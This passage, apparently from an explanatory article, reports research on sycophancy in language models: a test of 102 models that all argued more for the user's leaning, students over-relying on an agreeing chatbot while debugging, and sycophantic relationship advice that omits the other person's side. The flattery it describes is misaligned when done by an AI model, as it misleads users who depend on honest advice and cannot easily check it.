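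Language models newer than the ones in these experiments are also sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including leading ones available in September 2026, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. They found no significant trend since 2024.

Advice in text is often harder to check than a robot's claim about a box. The debugging students could run their programs and see whether the scores improved, but they still over-relied on the agreeing chatbot for nearly half of their work with it. Some blamed their own questions for the poor results. Users get even less feedback on advice about a quarrel, because there is no score. The best check would often be the other person's side of the story, but the sycophantic replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were significantly less likely to mention that person.
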